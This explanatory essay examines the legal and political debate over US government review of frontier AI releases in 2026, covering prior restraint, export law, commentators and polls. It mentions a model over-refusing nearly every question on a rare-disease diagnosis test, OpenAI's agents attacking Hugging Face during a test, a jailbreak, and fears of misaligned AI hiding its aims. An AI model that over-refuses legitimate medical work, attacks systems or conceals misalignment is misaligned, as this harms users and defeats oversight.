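*Freedman* allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo until a judge can review it, so the 90-minute deadline that Commerce gave Anthropic is not the main problem. Commerce could have stopped access on Friday and asked a court the next week to extend the ban. It would then have had to show the judge why Amazon's jailbreak made the model dangerous, which it never did in public.

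Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, was preparing to ask for an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Another order could raise the same question, but courts may never answer it if officials keep lifting orders before a judge rules.

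The preview of GPT-5.6 was shorter than the 14 days customs officers have, but only because officials happened to finish within that time. OpenAI had no date after which it could assume it was free to launch.

The government's best argument is that neither case involved censorship. Commerce wanted to keep a hacking tool from foreign military intelligence, and nobody has claimed that officials disliked GPT-5.6's opinions. If a court agreed, it would probably apply the looser rule from the Chicago case. Even under that rule, the lack of standards could be a problem. Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless", and the preview had no published standards either.

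Fable 5 returned with new safety classifiers. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that these are themselves a restraint, because Anthropic negotiated their thresholds with the Commerce Department in private and nobody can appeal against them. The classifiers block text by subject, and they stayed after the export controls ended. But Anthropic built them and agreed to use them, so a court would first have to find that the government had forced the company to do so.

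### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a company not to publish something and may argue with it in public, but they break the law if they use threats to stop it from publishing.

The Supreme Court drew that line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and told them it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the letters.

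In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to a regulator. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It endorsed four factors that lower courts use to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

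OpenAI's best evidence would be on the second question, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export controls against a competitor less than two weeks before he called Sam Altman. But Lutnick does not mention a penalty in any known account, and OpenAI described its own decision as voluntary, which would weaken its case on the third question. A judge would have little evidence on the first question without the text of the request or a recording of the call.

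A bigger obstacle is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect only speech. Officials targeted books in the first case and a political group's message in the second. If releasing a model is not speech, pressure to delay it does not violate the First Amendment under these precedents, though it may be unfair or even unlawful.

A developer would not have to prove that its model is speech if officials delayed the model to punish the company for speaking out, because the company's own statements are plainly protected, whatever the status of its weights. The district court that ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon relied on this kind of argument, which EFF also made in its brief. Such a case would be simpler, but the developer would have to prove the motive, and officials rarely put a motive like that in writing.

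Users would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed pressure from the Biden administration for the removal of their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 would have a similar problem, since OpenAI might have staged the launch anyway.

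### What Congress has already delegated

The June executive order cites no statute that would support a permit system. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block a mandatory system that lacked at least an arguable legal basis. Officials would therefore need to find that authority in an existing statute, and the two main candidates were both written for other purposes.

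The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 regulates the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. It does not give the Commerce Department general power over what an American company offers to Americans. Under an order like the June letter, a developer that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving citizens and permanent residents.

The section on emerging technologies expressly permits interim controls through a letter to a single company, but only for technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Commerce is not known to have run that process for Claude, which could have weakened its case under this section. But Commerce also relied on its regulation about military intelligence users, so losing on this point would not necessarily have invalidated the letter.

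The rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, although the company had never let the public download its models. The exemption fits published weights better, so export law may be weakest for models that cannot be withdrawn after release. The Biden administration had put some closed models' weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

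Treating a model's answers as exports would cause other problems. Just Security explains that models can probably generate technical information that export rules control, but those rules assume that a known sender is passing fixed information to a known recipient. A chatbot generates new answers for users whose identity may be unknown.

Emergency economic powers, which the government uses for sanctions, seem no better as a legal basis for mandatory approval. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using them to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that this limit covers Claude. According to War on the Rocks, Legion claimed in its complaint that the June order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

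The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their test results. Mark argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs, so it may support a duty to report but is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market. If Mark is right, forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do, would fit the act's purpose better than banning Claude's release, though it could still be unlawful for other reasons.

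### The limits of court review

A company challenging a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Congress excluded export controls from most of that act, including its requirement that agencies invite public comment and its rules on court review. The Commerce Department therefore does not have to defend an export decision as reasonable the way an environmental regulator would.

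Courts can still hear claims that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The second kind of claim is very hard to win. The textile company Changji Esquel tried it after the department put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's request for an injunction, holding that a challenger must show that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just make a plausible argument that it misread the law.

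This exclusion was a problem for the government in *Bernstein*, where the panel objected that officials had no firm deadline for deciding applications and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The current rules similarly require officials to resolve a licence application within 90 days or refer it to the president. If a court held that releasing a model is protected speech, the features that make export controls quick and convenient would weaken the government's defence of them.

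### Decisions of great consequence

The major questions doctrine is a further reason to doubt that officials can base an approval system on old statutes. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the Court found those words too vague to authorise so large a change.

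Mark is certain that requiring approval of AI models would trigger the major questions doctrine, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. That argument is persuasive for a general approval system. A letter about two models from one company is less obviously a major question, though Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as extending export law to the mere use of a model. If so, the same power would cover every hosted model in the country.

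The government could argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took that view in 2025, writing that Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs. But in February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that emergency economic powers did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. An administration that stretched export law into a licensing system could lose under either approach.

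### What a statute would need

The doctrine limits agencies, so Congress can satisfy it by passing a clear law. The statute would have to name the agency, state that it may block a release, and identify the models and dangers it covers. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal does not meet this standard, because it would make developers take part in testing but would not require models to pass.

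To meet the *Freedman* safeguards, the law could let a developer release a model after, say, 30 days unless the agency asked a court to block the release and proved the danger. Judges would also need a way to examine classified evidence. If a ban rested only on the National Security Agency's benchmark, the developer could hardly contest it without a representative cleared to see the results.

The agency would need to act faster than most regulators. According to Mark, a significant new rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and up to another 90 days in a second review. That is up to eight months, not counting drafting. Rules about military or foreign affairs are already exempt from the comment period, and Congress could shorten the timeline. Congress could also write the approval process into the statute and let the agency update only the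 technical tests.

Mark thinks such a law could survive. He expects courts to accept preventing AI disasters as at least an important interest, since they have accepted highway safety and saving energy. Even under strict scrutiny, he sees a precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Court let the government ban training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark could still write in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The government would now have much better evidence, including test results and real break-ins by AI agents.

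The TikTok case supports him too. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, although 170 million Americans used it to speak and listen. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied on the public record, not the government's classified evidence. But that law targeted a foreign adversary's control of an app, whereas an approval system would hold back American companies' products. The ruling also came almost nine months after the law was signed, and a frontier model would be old by then.

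Barthold's argument for TechFreedom leads to the opposite conclusion. If a model's answers are information that Americans have a right to receive, a law that withholds the model until officials approve it restricts a great deal of lawful speech to stop a little that is dangerous. The government could punish people who misuse a model, or require safeguards against particular attacks, without holding back the model's help with essays and tax returns. A court that accepted this argument would probably apply strict scrutiny, and exemptions would then weaken the government's case. A ban would be hard to justify as necessary if the law let anyone publish equally capable open weights, or if people could download a Chinese model that did the same thing.

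The objection is strong against a law covering every large model, but weaker against one limited to a few models with proven abilities to attack networks or help make weapons. Criminal law comes too late to prevent some of those harms, and attackers can get past safeguards. A narrow statute with a short deadline and review by a judge would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A statute that let officials test a model's political answers before release, as China does, would almost certainly be struck down.

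## How commentators and the public judge official involvement

What people think of how officials acted in 2026, when they had no clear power over releases, will partly determine whether Congress gives them one. Commentators disagree about how to describe what officials did. Some see a partnership and others a licensing system. Some worry about presidential power, the advantage to big companies or the race with China, and some think the government has done far too little. People who describe events the same way often want opposite remedies.

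### Partnership or licence

The administration presents its reviews as a partnership. In passages of the June executive order quoted by Just Security, it promises to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" instead of imposing "top-down" regulation. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group, praised this approach in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) for treating AI as a security issue "without pretending every model should need a federal permission slip".

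"Partnership" fairly describes the testing that began in 2024, which developers agreed to and could leave. It describes the events of June less well, because the administration never said what would happen to a developer that declined. OpenAI calls its own cooperation voluntary, but according to Just Security, one of its executives told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no laboratory should make such decisions alone.

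Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, thinks the reviews were never voluntary. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026, he recalls arguing at the signing that the order would create an involuntary licensing system. He considers the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 proof that he was right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get a licence. He thinks the administration did not know what safeguards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

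Officials cleared both models within two weeks of Ball's essay, so they could evidently recognise acceptable safeguards. But they didn't publish what had satisfied them, and the framework they finished in August reportedly leaves its main terms undefined. In November, developers still had little reason to think Ball's complaint was out of date.

Ball also argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that a short delay can be expensive because laboratories have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts three months, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 used up about a seventh of it. The loss would be smaller if officials delayed every developer equally, since competitors' next models would also come later. Ball adds that companies are building $100 billion data centres to serve customers worldwide, and could not pay for them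 by selling to a hundred approved firms.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly calls the process an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once and Future Fable 5*. In *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, he writes that a release now probably needs agreement from several offices, starting with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, and that nobody knows how many others have a veto. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that they have, though secrecy makes it hard to rule out.

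The word "licensing" makes the process sound more orderly than it was in one respect. A business can apply for a licence and find out whether it has one, but Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* points out that the list of approved organisations for the GPT-5.6 preview was private and that there was no way to apply to join it. The term also depends on a prediction about what would happen to a developer that refused, and no leading developer has openly done so.

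Some of these critics still want the government to be involved. Mowshowitz thinks the need for regulation grows as models become more capable. Before joining the White House, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws cover large AI developers as companies, instead of particular models or their uses. Such a law could require a company to manage its risks well without making each launch wait for official approval. The Center for American Progress, by contrast, would consider letting the president temporarily restrict individual models.

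### Who gains from the gate

Just Security published a different critique soon after Trump signed the order. It borrows an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state that controls a crucial point in a network, such as a payment system, can decide who else can use it. The article argues that the second Trump administration governs by controlling such chokepoints, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress. It compares the order to the administration's offer of privileged access to federal money for universities that accepted new obligations.

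On this account, the leading developers cooperate because they benefit too. They have borrowed or invested enormous sums and want protection from competitors, and a government review lets them present themselves as the responsible companies. The order says that agencies will design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Just Security also points out that the order doesn't require models to be released to the public, so officials and a few trusted partners could in principle keep one to themselves indefinitely.

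Later events support part of this argument. Officials cleared trusted partners one by one and shared the framework only with companies they had invited. But GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 reached the public within three weeks of being restricted. It is also not clear that the leading developers have gained, since the two best-documented restrictions delayed or interrupted their sales.

The chokepoint argument is also difficult to test, because it predicts both favours and punishments, and almost any decision about a company can be called one or the other. Comparing how officials treat similar models would be a better test. Officials reportedly thought GPT-5.6 was on par with Mythos, yet they sent Anthropic an enforceable order and OpenAI a request. Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not, which may be enough to explain the difference without favouritism.

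Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that choosing who gets a frontier model is a new kind of power and that nobody has settled who should hold it. The point applies to companies as well as presidents, since Anthropic itself picked the first users of Mythos Preview.

Stout praises the order but shares the worry about insiders. He fears that classified benchmarks and final federal decisions will create a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. As a warning, he cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government proposed in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls, with a built-in way for officials to listen. Stout says that security rules of that period show how such a system can protect established companies and slow innovation long before anyone admits it.

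He also doubts that each new model adds enough danger to justify its own review, because models seem to get gradually better at finding software flaws. The British tests suggest that gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. On the institute's simulated company network, Mythos Preview got only moderately further on average than the next best model, but it was the first to complete the whole attack. An attacker who needs every step to work gains much more from a model that sometimes finishes than from one that usually stops halfway.

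Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its August briefings. This may not hurt them much yet, because the framework reportedly covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities. But a start-up whose model first reached that level would be at a disadvantage against larger competitors that had helped write the rules and already knew them from earlier launches.

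Large customers may benefit sooner than large developers. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised clients to approach the agencies and try to become trusted partners. Small businesses are unlikely to have a lawyer who can help them do this.

### The race with China

Some conservatives and technology investors object to any delay because they think it helps China. Zach Laidlaw argues in Blaze Media (2026) that a 30-day pause gives China more time to steal American technology and overtake the United States, which would expose American systems to attacks the country could not match. At one point he concludes that the only answer is to develop faster.

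By the end of his article, Laidlaw has partly changed his mind. He notes that Chinese developers have made much of their progress by copying American ones, so slowing the American industry might slow them too. If that is true, he writes, the 30-day reviews are "undoubtedly the right call".

His second argument is probably the better one for reviews of hosted models. A laboratory cannot copy a model by distillation until it can use the model, so a review before release delays such copying, although it does not prevent spies from stealing the developer's weights. A review also delays sales more than research, since the developer can keep training its next model during the review.

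How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the American lead. CAISI estimated in the spring that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Even if a 30-day review stopped all progress, which it does not, it would shorten that lead by about an eighth. A single review therefore seems tolerable, but a series of long, unpredictable ones might not be.

A related complaint is that restrictions send customers to Chinese models. Monexus (2026), a little-known site, relays a researcher's view that Chinese open models are now technically better for some biotechnology work because American companies restrict theirs. The study in which Fable 5 refused nearly every question on a rare-disease diagnosis test gives the general idea some support. But Anthropic had built those biomedical safeguards before the government intervened, so the refusals came from the company's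 own filter rather than the government's review.

Some people claim that the United States now restricts its frontier AI more than China does. Mowshowitz responds in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that countries with more capable models have more to regulate. The comparison also depends on which restrictions one counts. China does not require developers to test for hacking ability before a launch, but it does require them to get a regulator's approval for their chatbots' political answers, which the United States does not.

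The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that bans can achieve much. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind Mythos and open-source models less than a year behind, so a ban can only postpone the problem. He is probably right, but even a month's delay is worth having if hospitals and banks can use it to fix their systems.

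### Those who want more

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks the government has done much too little. He wants developers to slow their race while models are around the human level, so that they have time to study how the models behave and check the models' work. Otherwise, he thinks someone will more likely than not build a superintelligent system that is misaligned and able to hide it. He also wants Congress to fund CAISI properly, by attaching the money to a bill the president can't easily veto, and to make companies say under oath whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests.

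The Leadership Now Project has a more limited plan. It wants a government power to halt dangerous deployments, mandatory reports of AI incidents, and rules on liability, according to Lau and colleagues.

The testing record supports the case for giving officials some power to stop a launch, since the British institute could not have blocked the release of GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI had misjudged its own safeguards.

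But a power over releases would not have stopped some of the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July while taking part in a test. Preventing that would have required rules about how developers train and test models, which is closer to what Wiblin has in mind. Any such power would also go, at least at first, to an administration that many supporters of the power distrust and to a testing office that has lost staff. The money Wiblin requests would address the loss of staff but not the distrust.

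### Agreement on publication

Critics on the left and right widely agree on procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties online, led the joint letter from both sides asking the White House to publish its framework. Ball and Stout, who both fear a licensing system, also object to hidden standards. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

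The Center for American Progress and Stout can agree because each can imagine an administration misusing the power. The Center is thinking mainly of Trump, while Stout warns about the leverage that future administrations would have. Published rules and a right of appeal would protect a company from misuse by Trump or a later administration.

The agreement would probably end if the debate turned to what the rules should say. If the White House released the text, Stout could use it to argue for fewer reviews, and the Center for American Progress could use it to argue for a statute that lets officials restrict a model. A coalition like this might get Congress to require publication, deadlines and written reasons. It is much less likely to get Congress to settle whether the government may refuse a release.

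### Is the alarm marketing?

Some commentators also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger of their models to sell them. Sam Altman made this charge against Anthropic in April, a couple of weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance the restricted launch was "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

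Nine weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies. This was awkward for Altman, but it does not show that he had adopted Anthropic's methods. The Center for American Progress quotes him announcing the limited preview as "bad news" and saying that it was happening at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". A company that wanted its product to look exclusive would be unlikely to apologise for limiting access. OpenAI may still have benefited a little, because customers could infer from the request that officials took GPT-5.6 as seriously as Mythos.

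The charge against Anthropic is harder to dismiss because the company was preparing to sell shares and the announcement brought its model a great deal of attention. Open models could also detect many of the flaws it had showcased. But the British tests suggest that Anthropic did not invent the danger, and the company gave up two months of general sales. The $100 million in Altman's joke matches the value of the free credits Anthropic had offered its partners, although companies often use free credits to win customers.

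When Anthropic opened the model to the public in June, Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). We would expect her to say this whether the restriction had been a precaution or a sales technique. Since a warning can be both sincere and profitable, it is better to judge it by whether independent testers can confirm it. That is a good argument for publishing their results.

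Official alarm is different because a company cannot control it. The export order made Fable 5 famous, but it also took the product away from paying customers. Anthropic evidently did not see such actions as good publicity, since it later warned investors that they could damage its reputation.

### What the polls asked

Americans tell pollsters that they want someone to check powerful AI models before release. Two surveys from June 2026 give the most detail. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, just before the export order, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the survey's exact wording. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

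| Pollster | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Government experts testing models before release, in cooperation with companies | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | A formal safety review before release | 65% support, 19% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether companies must submit models for review or may choose to | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
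| Verasight | Requiring independent review before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | Letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree on safety | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |

Part of the gap between 65% and 89% comes from how the pollsters asked the question. The AI Policy Institute gave arguments for and against a formal review and let people say they were not sure, which 15% did. Verasight's results for independent review have no undecided category, so some people without a firm view probably chose "support". Verasight also asked about review by an independent third party rather than the government.

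The AI Policy Institute's most striking result is that 78% of respondents supported mandatory safety standards and 8% supported no regulation. But few people would choose "no regulation" as the question described it, because that option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the alternative was presented as a way to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or escaping human control. When respondents were offered a formal review or "light-touch oversight", in which companies mostly test their own models, 20% chose light-touch oversight.

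None of the questions in the table covers mandatory approval of every powerful model. "Required review" means that a company must submit its model, but the question doesn't specify whether officials could then block its release. Verasight asked about blocking models already found to pose a risk, but whether a model poses a risk is often in dispute. The questions also don't cover whether the tests should be secret or whether the White House should choose a model's first customers.

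Four in five adults would let the government block a risky system, but only about half would give it the final say in a dispute with a company. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Forty-three percent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

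Other polls find the same preference for someone other than the president. In 2025 Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 54% wanted the government to write the rules. Late that year, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* offered only two choices in February and March 2026, the federal government or the states. It found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

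People can consider federal action on AI urgent and still doubt that the government will do it well. A Fox News poll early in 2026 found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). By May, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

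Republicans and Democrats differ little. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review. More Republicans than Democrats favoured government testing (65% to 56%), and more Democrats than Republicans favoured required review (70% to 62%), although gaps of that size could be due to chance in groups this small. A poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported testing AI programs before use, and says overall support has barely changed since 2024. Age makes more difference than party, as only half of voters under 35 in the AI Policy Institute's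 survey chose required review.

The November exit polls are much weaker evidence of public views on model releases. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters told NBC News that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues say the NBC question also covered AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that most thought AI did more harm than good. Neither account mentions a question about reviewing or approving models.

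Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This is compatible with voters calling AI a major issue, because a voter can call several issues major but may have only one that decides the vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

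Local votes were clearer. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests in November. A politician could satisfy many of those voters by blocking a data centre, without taking a position on who may release a model.
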